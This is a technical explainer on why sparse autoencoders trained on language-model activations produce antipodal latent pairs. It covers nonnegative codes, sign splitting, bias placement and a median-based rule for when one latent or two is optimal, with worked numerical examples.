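# Antipodal latent pairs in sparse autoencoders and the signed variables they may represent

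## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what a signed variable is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name. The amount of each direction in the sum is never negative.

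Trained sparse autoencoders often contain antipodal pairs, two directions that point in almost exactly opposite ways. A natural explanation is that the language model has one quantity that can go up or down from some reference point, and the autoencoder needs two directions to represent it because its activations cannot be negative. It is not obvious whether this explanation is right for a given pair, for reasons that depend on how the autoencoder works.

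### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector x. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output back to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at any layer as the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components have added to it. Because the model builds the vector by addition, it is reasonable to try to decompose it into a sum.

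The d entries are often hard to interpret one at a time, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that this comes from superposition, in which the model encodes more features than it has dimensions by storing them along nearly orthogonal directions. Neurons can also respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. In the residual stream, a second reason is that no operation singles out the individual axes, so a feature may lie along any direction.

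So researchers look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α measures how strongly that feature is present for this token. Barez and colleagues count in its favour that simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and that adding a direction to the activations can change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. They also list counterexamples, features that a single line does not describe well, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

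The strengths α in that sum are real coefficients that can be negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that when the context involves a monarch, the sign of one coefficient can determine whether "king" or "queen" fits. The coefficients in a standard sparse autoencoder are never negative, so none of them can encode this distinction by its sign.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so the autoencoder has to learn them. Each unit of its hidden layer is a latent. (Many authors say "feature", but that word also means the thing in the language model that the unit may or may not pick out.) With n latents, where n is much larger than d, the computation has two steps:

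z = σ(Wx + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W is one latent's encoder direction, and its dot product with x measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Adding the latent's offset, an entry of c, gives the latent's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, and the result is the code z.

The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds the bias b. When no latent is active, the reconstruction x̂ equals b, so b is the origin to which the latents' contributions are added. In some designs, such as the one in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the encoder also subtracts b from x first.

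Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Far fewer latents are active on any one token. In autoencoders that fix the number of active latents in advance, Barez and colleagues report that values from 32 to 150 are common.

Training pushes on two things at once. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the usual loss, leaving aside optional helper terms, as

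L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ, and a larger λ leads to fewer active latents and more reconstruction error. Ideally the penalty would be L0, the number of active latents, but L0 is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and gradient descent can't minimize it. Early sparse autoencoders used L1 instead, the sum of the activations.

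The L1 penalty increases with the size of each activation, so activations come out systematically too small. The penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder column. The usual way to prevent this rescaling is to fix every decoder column at length one.

### Why no activation falls below zero

The function σ has three common forms. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. JumpReLU gives each latent a positive threshold θ and zeroes every pre-activation below it. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and zeroes the others. It needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes the number of latents kept.

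Suppose four latents have these pre-activations for one token:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The three functions give different outputs for the small positive values, but all of them set −2.0 to zero. The TopK rule alone would keep −2.0 with k = 4, so Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code. They add that the ReLU makes no visible difference to training, because for reasonable k the largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

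The −2.0 may be meaningful, because it shows that the activation vector extends a fair way in the direction opposite to the third latent's encoder direction. That latent cannot represent this information, so the reconstruction loses it unless another latent points the opposite way.

This loss comes from requiring activations to be non-negative, not from sparsity. Zhu and colleagues derive all three functions from one optimisation problem in which the two requirements are separate. For a single latent with pre-activation u, the activation is the value v ≥ 0 that minimises ½(v − u)² plus a sparsity penalty. If the penalty is λ for any nonzero v, the objective equals λ at v = u and ½u² at v = 0, so the latent keeps its value only when u exceeds √(2λ). This is JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ). If the penalty is λv, the solution is max(u − λ, 0), which is a ReLU with the L1 shrinkage built in. Replacing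 the penalty with a cap of k on the number of nonzero activations gives TopK.

The condition v ≥ 0 is a separate assumption in each case. Without it, u = −2 passes the same test as u = 2. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose AbsTopK, an encoder that keeps large values of either sign. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, calls nonnegativity "a common but non-essential choice" that reflects the idea that a component should contribute in only one direction.

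### The same model as a matrix factorization

It helps to look at many tokens together. Collect N activation vectors, subtract the bias from each, and stack them as the columns of a matrix X with d rows and N columns. Stack the codes the same way into Z, with n rows and N columns. The autoencoder's claim about the data is then

X ≈ DZ, with Z ≥ 0

The entries of D can be positive or negative. Each column of Z is one token's code, and each row is one latent's activations across all tokens.

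Standard sparse coding lets the code take both signs, so features can add or subtract, as *Non-negative sparse coding* describes. Nonnegative matrix factorization requires both the dictionary and the code to be nonnegative, and on photographs of faces it produced parts such as lips, noses and eyes. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization constrains only the code and leaves the dictionary free, as a sparse autoencoder does. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it directly to a language model's neurons because their activations are often negative.

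Antipodal pairs are both possible and useful only in this last arrangement, where the entries of D can have either sign but those of Z cannot be negative. If every entry of D had to be zero or positive, no two columns could point in opposite directions. If Z could be negative, a second column pointing the opposite way would add nothing, because the first could already represent both directions.

With one active latent, the reconstruction can lie anywhere on a ray that starts at the bias and extends along the latent's decoder direction. Covering a whole line therefore takes two latents with opposite decoder directions. With several active latents, the reconstruction lies in the cone that their rays span, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes.

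In a pure factorization, each code can be whatever fits best, whereas a trained autoencoder has to compute the code from x in a single step. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, doubt that so simple an encoder can find the best codes in general. This is one of three problems that they change the architecture and the training procedure to address. The simple encoder does scale to the millions or billions of tokens that language-model work needs, unlike classical methods, which search for each code separately. Because it may not find the best codes, a theorem about the best factorization is evidence about trained autoencoders but not proof.

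### Density and angle

The activation density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, or equivalently the fraction of nonzero entries in its row of Z. A latent that represents a single landmark might have a density of one in a million. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense when its density is above 0.1.

Few latents are dense. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06%, or under 80, were active on more than a tenth of tokens. Even so, 80 latents that were each active on a tenth of tokens would account for eight active latents on an average token, a noticeable share of a code with perhaps 60 nonzero entries.

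The other measurement is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposite. For decoder columns of length one, it is the dot product. Two latents form an antipodal pair when their decoder directions have a cosine similarity near −1, and usually their encoder directions do too. Comparing the encoder and decoder directions separately is useful because the encoder directions determine when the latents are active and the decoder directions determine what they add to the reconstruction.

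### Three things that can lie along one line

Together, the two latents in an antipodal pair cover a line through the language model's activation space, and the activations spread out along that line on both sides of the bias. At least three different situations could produce this pattern.

The language model may have a signed variable, a single quantity that can vary in either direction from a reference point. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an everyday example, since −5 and +12 are values of the same quantity. In a language model, the variable might be a token's position relative to the middle of a passage, negative near the beginning and positive near the end. This is plausible because Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole input.

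A feature may instead be one-sided, meaning that it is either absent or present to some degree. Rainfall, for example, is zero or a positive number of millimetres. Whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge is plausibly also one-sided, and one latent should be enough to represent it, provided the bias sits at the "absent" end.

The autoencoder learns its bias from data, so the bias may not sit at a feature's zero point. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 10 along its direction and the bias settles at 6. Measured from the bias, tokens without the feature lie at −6 and tokens with the most of it lie at +4. The feature is never negative, but its values fall on both sides of the bias, so an autoencoder may represent it with two latents.

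The remaining possibility is two one-sided features that never occur together. A car's accelerator and brake are separate devices, and a driver normally presses one at a time, but an instrument that recorded only the car's acceleration would show a single number that could be positive or negative. Categories such as "mammal" and "fish", which Dorrell uses as examples of features that exclude each other, could behave this way in a language model. Exclusive features could just as well lie at right angles, but a model short of dimensions could put both on one line while losing little information, since a token never has both and its side of the line shows which one it has.

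Much of the published discussion considers only the first possibility. Zhu and colleagues describe "male" and "female" latents as fragments of one semantic axis that the nonnegativity constraint has split. Nelson and colleagues count the opposing columns as wasted capacity that halves what the dictionary can represent. Both readings may well be correct for many pairs, but they assume that there was a single axis to begin with. A cosine similarity of −1 does not establish that or show which of the three possibilities produced the pair.

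## How a nonnegative code fixes signs and splits a signed variable in two

Because activations cannot be negative, each decoder direction in a dictionary has a fixed sign, and a quantity with values on both sides of the bias uses two latents. Both effects are easiest to see by first considering an autoencoder that allows negative activations.

### Signed codes and the sign-flip ambiguity

Suppose latents can have negative activations. A latent with decoder direction φ and activation 3 adds 3φ to the reconstruction, and so does a latent with direction −φ and activation −3. Negating a column of D and the matching row of Z therefore leaves the reconstruction of every token unchanged.

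This works for any set of latents at once. Let F be an n × n diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each +1 or −1. Then DF is the dictionary with some columns reversed, and FZ is the code with the matching rows negated. F times itself is the identity matrix, so

(DF)(FZ) = D(FF)Z = DZ

The sparsity penalty is the same too. For a signed code, L1 sums the absolute values of the activations, so neither L1 nor L0 depends on their signs. Each of the n latents has two possible orientations, so every solution belongs to a family of 2ⁿ equally good ones (*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, 2014). The order of the latents is also arbitrary, which brings the total to 2ⁿ · n! equivalent solutions (*On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning*, 2011), or 384 for a dictionary of four latents.

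This freedom is the sign-flip ambiguity. It does not affect the reconstruction, but the sign of an activation has no meaning until someone checks which tokens give positive activations and which give negative ones. Zhu and colleagues show a latent in their signed autoencoder that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", though training could just as well have produced the reverse.

### What nonnegativity removes

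If Z must be nonnegative, a latent that is active on even one token cannot have its sign flipped, because negating its row of Z would make a positive number negative. A latent that is never active can still be flipped, but this changes nothing. If all four latents in the small dictionary are sometimes active, 24 of its 384 versions remain, one for each ordering.

A latent can still be rescaled, because multiplying its activations by a positive number γ and dividing its decoder column by γ keeps the activations nonnegative. For this reason, *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorization identifiable if every solution matches the true factors up to reordering and rescaling.

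If every column must have length one, γ can only be 1 or −1. Excluding γ = −1, which flips the sign, requires nonnegativity. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) describes the case without nonnegativity, in which fixing the column lengths leaves both order and sign ambiguous. Some autoencoders leave the lengths free and instead penalize each activation multiplied by the length of its column. Dorrell shows that this penalty gives the same optimal solutions up to rescaling.

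These are only the ambiguities that every dictionary has. A quite different dictionary might still fit the data equally well.

### Splitting one value into two activations

Suppose the language model has a signed variable a along a direction φ of length one, so that x = b + aφ. A signed latent could have the activation a. A nonnegative latent can't when a is below zero. But any number is the difference of two nonnegative numbers, its positive part and its negative part:

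a⁺ = max(a, 0), a⁻ = max(−a, 0), a = a⁺ − a⁻

Multiplying by φ gives

aφ = a⁺φ + a⁻(−φ)

Both coefficients on the right are nonnegative, so the autoencoder can represent the variable with two latents, one with direction φ and activation a⁺ and the other with direction −φ and activation a⁻. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) calls this sign splitting.

Optimization researchers use the same identity on purpose. *Sparse Channel Reconstruction With Nonconvex Regularizer via DC Programming* (2021), a paper on wireless signals, splits a signed vector this way so that the L1 norm becomes a plain sum and the problem becomes a quadratic program with simple bounds.

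Here is an example with a two-dimensional activation space, φ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 2):

| Token | x | a | Latent with direction φ | Latent with direction −φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 6) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | (2.5, 4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−2, −2) | −5 | 0 | 5 |

For token 4, the reconstruction is (1, 2) + 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−2, −2), which is exact.

A single signed latent would have the activations 5, 2.5, 0 and −5, with an L1 norm of 12.5 and three nonzero entries. The pair has the same L1 norm and the same number of nonzero entries. This is true for any signed activation a, because a⁺ + a⁻ = |a| and at most one of a⁺ and a⁻ is nonzero. In a TopK autoencoder, the pair also takes up one of the k places on a token, as a signed latent would.

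An antipodal pair differs from a signed latent in width, using two dictionary columns instead of one. How much this matters depends on how common pairs are. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a nonnegative dictionary needs H latents, and a fraction p of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs H(1 − p/2). With 131,000 latents and p = 2%, that saves about 1,300. Nelson and colleagues claim that opposing columns halve what a dictionary can represent, but this is true only at p = 1, when every feature belongs to a pair.

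The extra column does add a little flexibility, because the two directions need not be exactly opposite and each latent can have its own threshold. If the activations bend slightly as they pass the bias, a pair of latents can fit the bend, which a single signed latent can't do.

### Why the two latents are not active together

The split into a⁺ and a⁻ is not the only nonnegative code that works. Add a constant r > 0 to both activations:

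(a⁺ + r)φ + (a⁻ + r)(−φ) = aφ

The two additions cancel, so on token 1 the activations (5, 0) and (7, 2) both give 5φ. Every exact code for the pair consists of a⁺ and a⁻ with the same nonnegative amount added to each. If two nonnegative activations have difference a, subtracting the smaller one from both keeps the difference at a and makes one of them zero, so the results must be a⁺ and a⁻.

The reconstruction error therefore cannot determine r, but the sparsity penalty can. The L1 penalty rises by 2r, from 5 to 9 on token 1. L0 also rises, from one active latent to two, or from none to two on token 3. Both penalties are smallest at r = 0, where at most one of the two latents is active.

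Algorithms that work directly with the two parts must also keep their product at zero for every coordinate. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that one such method, gradient projection, will not produce sparse solutions otherwise.

If the two latents are never active together, their activation densities sum to at most 1, so the one that fires less often is active on at most half of the tokens.

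If the two opposite latents in a trained pair are never active on the same token, the training objective is enough to explain it, whatever the language model does. Suppose the model has two separate features, and on some token it adds 5φ for one and −3φ for the other. The autoencoder receives only the sum, 2φ, and the best code along this line has one latent active at 2. The code therefore doesn't show that both features were present.

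### The encoder and its dead zone

A trained autoencoder has to compute both activations from x in one step. If w is the encoder direction and t = w · (x − b), the pair has the form

z₊ = ReLU(t − θ)

z₋ = ReLU(−t − θ)

With θ = 0, the activations of the two latents are exactly the positive and negative parts of t. With θ > 0, both latents are off whenever t lies between −θ and θ, an interval called the dead zone. In the full activation space, the dead zone is a slab centred on the bias, and the pair adds nothing to the reconstruction of any token whose activation lies inside it.

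An L1 penalty produces such a threshold. Suppose w = φ and the activations minimize

½(t − z₊ + z₋)² + λ(z₊ + z₋)

At the minimum, at most one of the two latents has a nonzero activation, so each side reduces to the problem for a single latent. Its solution is max(u − λ, 0) for pre-activation u, which gives the pair above with θ = λ. With λ = 1, the four tokens in the table have activations of 4, 1.5, 0 and 4 on their respective sides, and each nonzero value has been shrunk by 1. A token at t = 0.7 activates neither latent, so its reconstruction along this line is the bias.

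The dead zone comes from sparsity. A signed latent with the same L1 penalty would also be zero between −λ and λ, and its activation would always equal z₊ − z₋. The other activation functions change the details:

- With JumpReLU there is a dead zone but no shrinkage, so a pre-activation just above θ keeps its full value.
- With TopK the dead zone has no fixed width. The pair is off when |t| is smaller than the k-th largest pre-activation, which varies from token to token.

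When both latents are off, the signed variable is still present but close to its reference point, and the code no longer shows which side it is on.

The encoder does not force θ to be positive. If θ = −1, both latents are active for t between −1 and 1, and at t = 0 each has activation 1 and they cancel. The reconstruction is also distorted, since it equals 2t inside this interval, t + 1 above it, and t − 1 below it. The sparsity penalty still applies to activations that cancel, so training should usually move away from such a pair.

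A one-step encoder often cannot find the best code, but opposite directions are not the cause. Dorrell notes that such an encoder can be enough when no two decoder columns have a positive dot product, and opposite columns have a dot product of −1. An autoencoder with one opposite pair on each axis of the activation space would meet this condition. It would have twice as many columns as dimensions, which is the most the condition permits. Real dictionaries are much wider, so they cannot meet it.

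### "Positive" depends on the bias

The value a is a distance from b along φ. If b moves, a changes on every token, and so can its sign. The four tokens from the table stay where they are in the following comparison, and only the bias moves:

| Bias | Values along φ | Latents used | Total L1 cost | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5, 2.5, 0, −5 | φ and −φ | 12.5 | 3 |
| (−2, −2) | 10, 7.5, 5, 0 | φ only | 22.5 | 3 |
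| (4, 6) | 0, −2.5, −5, −10 | −φ only | 17.5 | 3 |

All three reconstructions are exact. When the bias is at either end of the data, the variable measured from it never changes sign, so a single latent is enough. Moving the bias can therefore create or remove a pair without any change in the language model.

In this example, L0 is the same in every row, and L1 is lowest for the pair. In general, the best arrangement for an autoencoder depends on how the values are distributed and on the optimal bias, which Dorrell calculates.

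A bias outside the range of the data is never best under an L1 penalty. If the bias were below every value, the latent would be active on every token, and its smallest activation would be above zero. Subtracting that smallest activation from every activation and shifting the bias to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Dorrell uses this argument to assume that every latent in an optimal solution is off on at least one token.

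The comparison also shows that the earlier claim, that nonnegativity fixes the sign, holds only when the bias is fixed. The last two rows each have one nonnegative latent, and the two latents point in opposite directions. A feature such as "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge" could in principle have a latent that is active on every passage about anything else, with the bias set to represent the feature as present. That latent would reconstruct the data just as well, but it would incur a much higher sparsity penalty because it would be active on nearly every token.

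### What uniqueness theorems cover

The columns φ and −φ sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent, and adding the same amount r to both activations does not change the reconstruction.

Much of the theory on recovering a true dictionary from data assumes independent columns, but φ and −φ are linearly dependent. *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) assumes a square dictionary of full rank and recovers it only up to the order and sign of its columns, so φ and −φ would count as the same column. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) covers dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions.

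Sparse autoencoders have many more columns than dimensions, so these theorems would not apply to them even without antipodal pairs. For wide dictionaries, the natural replacement is to require that every small group of columns is linearly independent. If every 2k columns are independent, two different codes with k active latents each cannot give the same vector, because their difference would be a combination of at most 2k columns that equals zero. An antipodal pair breaks this condition at k = 1. In a signed code, activation 5 on φ and activation −5 on −φ give the same vector.

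Nonnegativity solves part of the problem because it rules out the −5. Along a single line, the sparsest nonnegative code for a given dictionary is unique, by the argument about r, but this does not show that the data determine the dictionary.

In a setting closer to an autoencoder's, *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the true sources of the data with nonnegative activations and a bias. Recovery means that each latent follows at most one source, up to scaling and a constant offset. By this definition, a latent with activation a + 5 would recover the signed variable in the table, but the two latents of a split pair would not, because each stays at zero over half of the variable's range. If we instead list a⁺ and a⁻ as two separate sources, the same pair recovers both perfectly. The definition starts from a list of sources, so it can't determine whether the language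 model has one signed variable or two one-sided features.

### Is the constraint a good one?

Nonnegative activations suit one-sided features such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which a negative amount has no clear meaning. With the nonnegativity constraint, a higher activation always means more of one thing, and two unrelated features can't share a latent by taking opposite signs.

Zhu and colleagues object that the nonnegativity constraint either splits a two-directional concept into separate latents or loses one of its directions. A direction is lost if the dictionary has no latent for it. If the dictionary has latents for both directions, they reconstruct the same values as one signed latent, with the same L1 and L0, so the objection is then about how the concept is described. A researcher who finds a "female" latent may label it without noticing that a "male" latent lies on the same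 line, and may then count one concept as two.

How often this happens depends on how many pairs really are halves of one concept. Wieciech and colleagues also worry about wasted latents, and give "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as an example of a split axis. But in their blinded audit, judges could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a signed latent, or for the two latents in a nearly opposite pair from a nonnegative autoencoder. Some of those axes may be hard to name, but the audit suggests that "male" and "female" are an unusually tidy example. It also weakens the assumption that a typical pair is one concept split by the nonnegativity constraint.

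## When the best dictionary uses one latent and when it uses two

The autoencoder learns its bias, and moving the bias along a line can create or remove an antipodal pair. Whether the best dictionary contains the pair therefore depends on where the best bias lies. Dorrell answers this exactly for data in which each activation vector is a single number. The result also covers higher-dimensional vectors that all lie on one line, since a single number gives each vector's position.

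When the sparsity penalty is small, the best dictionary uses one latent if at least half of the tokens share the variable's lowest value, or if at least half share its highest. Otherwise it uses two latents that point in opposite directions.

### The loss

Dorrell minimises the average over tokens of

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0 and every column of D of length one

This is the L1 loss from earlier with 2λ in place of λ, which avoids factors of ½ in later formulas. The minimisation is over the dictionary, the bias and the codes themselves, with no encoder. Researchers call this problem dictionary learning.

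When x is a single number, a column of length one can only be +1 or −1, so a dictionary with a thousand latents still has at most two different columns. Adding a latent that shares a direction with an existing one doesn't change the loss. Suppose most tokens lie between 0 and 1 and a small cluster lies near 10. Dorrell asks whether the cluster should have its own latent. That latent would have direction +1, just like the latent for the ordinary tokens. A token at 10 needs the same total activation whichever latent supplies it, and the L1 penalty depends only on the total.

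### One ray for each token

Dorrell gives two proofs that two latents are enough. The first step of the simpler proof holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose a token's code has two active latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and activations 3 and 4. Together they move the reconstruction from the bias b to b + (3, 4), with an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) would reach the same point with an activation of 5. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so if the dictionary can have any number of columns, the best code for a token has one active latent, whose direction points from the bias to the token.

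Let r be the token's distance from the bias. With the same L1 shrinkage as before, the best activation is max(r − λ, 0), and the lowest possible cost for the token is then

r² if r ≤ λ

2λr − λ² if r > λ

For a given bias, no dictionary of any width can do better than this. A dictionary reaches the minimum if it has a column pointing from the bias toward each token more than λ away. Tokens closer than λ activate nothing, so they need no column. On a line, only two directions lead away from the bias, so two latents are always enough. If every token more than λ away lies on the same side of the bias, one is enough.

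### Where the best bias lies

Once a token is more than λ from the bias, its loss grows by 2λ per unit of distance, whether the token is at 3 or at 300. If the bias moves up by a small δ, the loss rises by 2λδ for each token below it and falls by 2λδ for each token above it. The bias should therefore move toward the side with more tokens until the two sides have equal numbers. When λ is small and hardly any tokens lie within λ of the bias, this point is the median.

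In more than one dimension, the same argument gives the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens. With larger λ, the r² part of the loss applies to more tokens, so the best bias is a compromise between a median and a mean.

The median can be far from the mean. Take five tokens at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, with λ = 0.5. The mean is 4, but the best bias is the median, 2:

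| x | Latent with direction +1 | Latent with direction −1 | Reconstruction | Error, x − x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 11.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

The token at 14 shares a latent with the token at 3. Moving it to 1,000 would change its activation but not the bias.

Every token with an active latent has an error of λ if it lies above the bias and −λ if it lies below. The errors must sum to zero, because otherwise a small shift of the bias would reduce the squared error without changing the sparsity penalty. When almost every token has an active latent, the errors cancel only if equally many tokens lie on each side of the bias, which again puts the bias at the median.

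### The proof from optimality conditions

Dorrell's longer proof uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a minimum must satisfy when some quantities cannot be negative. Under these conditions, either an activation is positive and a small change in it leaves the loss unchanged to first order, or it is zero and increasing it would not lower the loss.

Dorrell first lets the decoder columns have any length, which only rescales the solution, and then solves for the dictionary and the bias, leaving a loss that depends on the activations alone. Let aᵢ be the error on token i divided by λ. For latent d, let μ be its total activation over all tokens, and let α be the sum over tokens of its activation times aᵢ. The conditions become:

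- αaᵢ = μ on every token where latent d is active
- αaᵢ ≤ μ on every token where it is off

So aᵢ has the same value, μ/α, on all the tokens that activate a given latent. Suppose two latents both have positive α but different values of μ/α. On a token that activates the latent with the larger value, aᵢ equals that larger value, and the other latent must be off. But the second condition requires aᵢ to be at most the smaller value, which is a contradiction. All latents with positive α therefore share one value of μ/α, and by the same argument all latents with negative α share another. The latents therefore form at most two groups, however wide the dictionary is.

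In the first group, α = aᵢμ and aᵢ = μ/α by definition, so aᵢ² = 1 and aᵢ is +1 or −1. These values correspond to errors of +λ and −λ, respectively.

With columns of length one, the two activations have the form already derived for a pair under an L1 penalty:

z₊ = max(x − b − λ, 0)

z₋ = max(b − x − λ, 0)

Dorrell measures the data from its mean, and finds that a single number τ sets the threshold for both latents. (His symbol is θ, which already means something else here.) The bias is the mean plus τ, and τ must satisfy

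τ = average of z₋ − average of z₊

Since z₋ and z₊ depend on τ, Dorrell finds τ numerically by trying many values. In the five-token example, the averages are 0.4 and 2.4, so τ is −2 and the bias is 4 − 2 = 2. The latent with direction +1 switches on at b + λ and the other at b − λ, so changing the bias shifts both thresholds by the same amount.

A one-step encoder can compute both activations exactly, so for scalar data the theorem covers standard ReLU autoencoders as well as dictionary learning.

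### The threshold at one half

Under the median rule, the pair reduces to one latent when at least half of the tokens share the lowest value, because the median is then that value and no value lies below the bias. Dorrell also derives the threshold by starting from a single latent and asking when a second one would help.

Let q be the share of tokens at the lowest value, and suppose that λ is small compared with the gaps between values. All the other tokens activate the single latent and have an error of +λ. For the errors to sum to zero, each token at the lowest value must have a negative error of size

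λ(1 − q)/q

A second latent with direction −1 could reduce that error. Near zero activation, each unit of activation reduces the squared error by twice the size of the error and costs 2λ in penalty. The second latent is therefore worthwhile only if some token has an error larger than λ, and the single latent is stable if

λ(1 − q)/q ≤ λ

which simplifies to 1 − q ≤ q, or q ≥ ½. At q = 0.7, the error at the lowest value is about 0.43λ, and a second latent would only add cost. At q = 0.4, the error is 1.5λ, and the second latent lowers the loss.

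Comparing errors with λ is a general test. Dorrell shows that if a solution is locally optimal and no token has an error larger than λ, then no dictionary of any width can do better.

The same argument applies when a feature is at full strength on most tokens, say 70%. The best bias is then at full strength, and the one latent points opposite to the feature and measures how much of it is missing. A label based on that latent's most active tokens would describe the feature's absence.

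At most half of the tokens lie on each side of a median, so it also follows that no latent in an optimal small-penalty solution is active on more than half of them. Dorrell connects this with the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied, though Sun and colleagues also cite earlier reports of latents active on more than 50% of tokens.

### Three variables

The rule can assign a pair of latents to a variable that is never negative, and a single latent to a variable that is active on nearly a third of tokens. In the three cases below, λ is small enough that the reconstruction is essentially exact, so only the average L1 penalty matters.

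| Variable | Best bias | Latents | Activation density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on 40% of tokens, spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 60% | 1/6 | Two | 50% and 50% |
| −1 on 2%, 0 on 96%, +1 on 2% | 0 | Two | 2% and 2% |
| Zero on 70%, spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 30% | 0 | One | 30% |

**A pair without negative values.** In the first case, 40% of tokens are at zero and another 10% lie between 0 and 1/6, so the median is 1/6. With the bias at zero, one latent can represent everything, with an average activation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.300. With the bias at 1/6, a pair represents the values on either side. The tokens at zero contribute 0.4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.067 to its average activation. The remaining tokens are an average of 13/36 away from 1/6, so they contribute 0.6 × 13/36 ≈ 0.217. The total is 0.283, so the pair has the lower average activation.

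This variable is one-sided, like rainfall, and is exactly zero on 40% of tokens. The best L1 dictionary still represents it with two opposite latents, one that activates above 1/6 and one that activates below 1/6. The first latent's activation reaches 5/6, while the second's reaches only 1/6.

The best dictionary uses a pair only when the penalty λ is small. For this distribution, the best bias is exactly 1/6 for every λ up to 1/6. At λ = 0.1, each latent is active on 44% of tokens. Above λ = 1/6, the tokens at zero lie within λ of the bias, so the second latent is never active.

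**A pair of rare latents.** The median in the second case is 0, with tokens on both sides. The pair has an average L1 penalty of 0.04. To represent all three values exactly, a single latent would need the bias at −1. The 96% of tokens at zero would then each need an activation of 1, and the average penalty would be 1.00.

Dorrell summarises the rule by saying that a variable active less than half the time gets one latent. That summary could be misread, because this variable is nonzero on only 4% of tokens but still counts as dense. Dorrell defines sparsity as the share of tokens at the lowest value, which is 2% here. Neither of the variable's latents would count as dense under the 0.1 cut-off, however, so a search for pairs among dense latents would miss this pair.

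**A frequent latent without a partner.** In the third case, zero is both the lowest value and the median. Raising the bias by δ would add δ to the activation on 70% of tokens and remove at most δ on the other 30%. Raising it to 0.1, for example, would increase the average L1 penalty from 0.150 to 0.193. The single latent is dense, since it is active on 30% of tokens, but it has no opposite.

### Simulations

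Dorrell checked the scalar result by training ten nonnegative latents to encode one number, optimizing their activations directly by gradient descent. Only two ended up with nonzero activations, and their responses matched the formulas. In another simulation he varied the share of tokens at the lowest value, and the solution changed from two latents to one when that share was about one half, as the theory predicts.

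In the first of these results, training found a solution with two active latents, but the theorem does not require exactly two. Several latents that share a direction can divide the tokens among themselves without changing the total loss, so solutions with three, five or ten active latents are equally good. Dorrell does not explain why training produced two, and writes only that the choice "somehow results from optimisation".

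In one two-dimensional experiment, a dictionary of thirty latents was trained on data in the shape of a cross. The geometric median of the data is at the centre of the cross, and four rays from there are enough to reach every token. Only four of the thirty latents were active, one for each arm. Opposite arms give opposite dictionary columns, so the dictionary has an antipodal pair for each of the two lines that form the cross.

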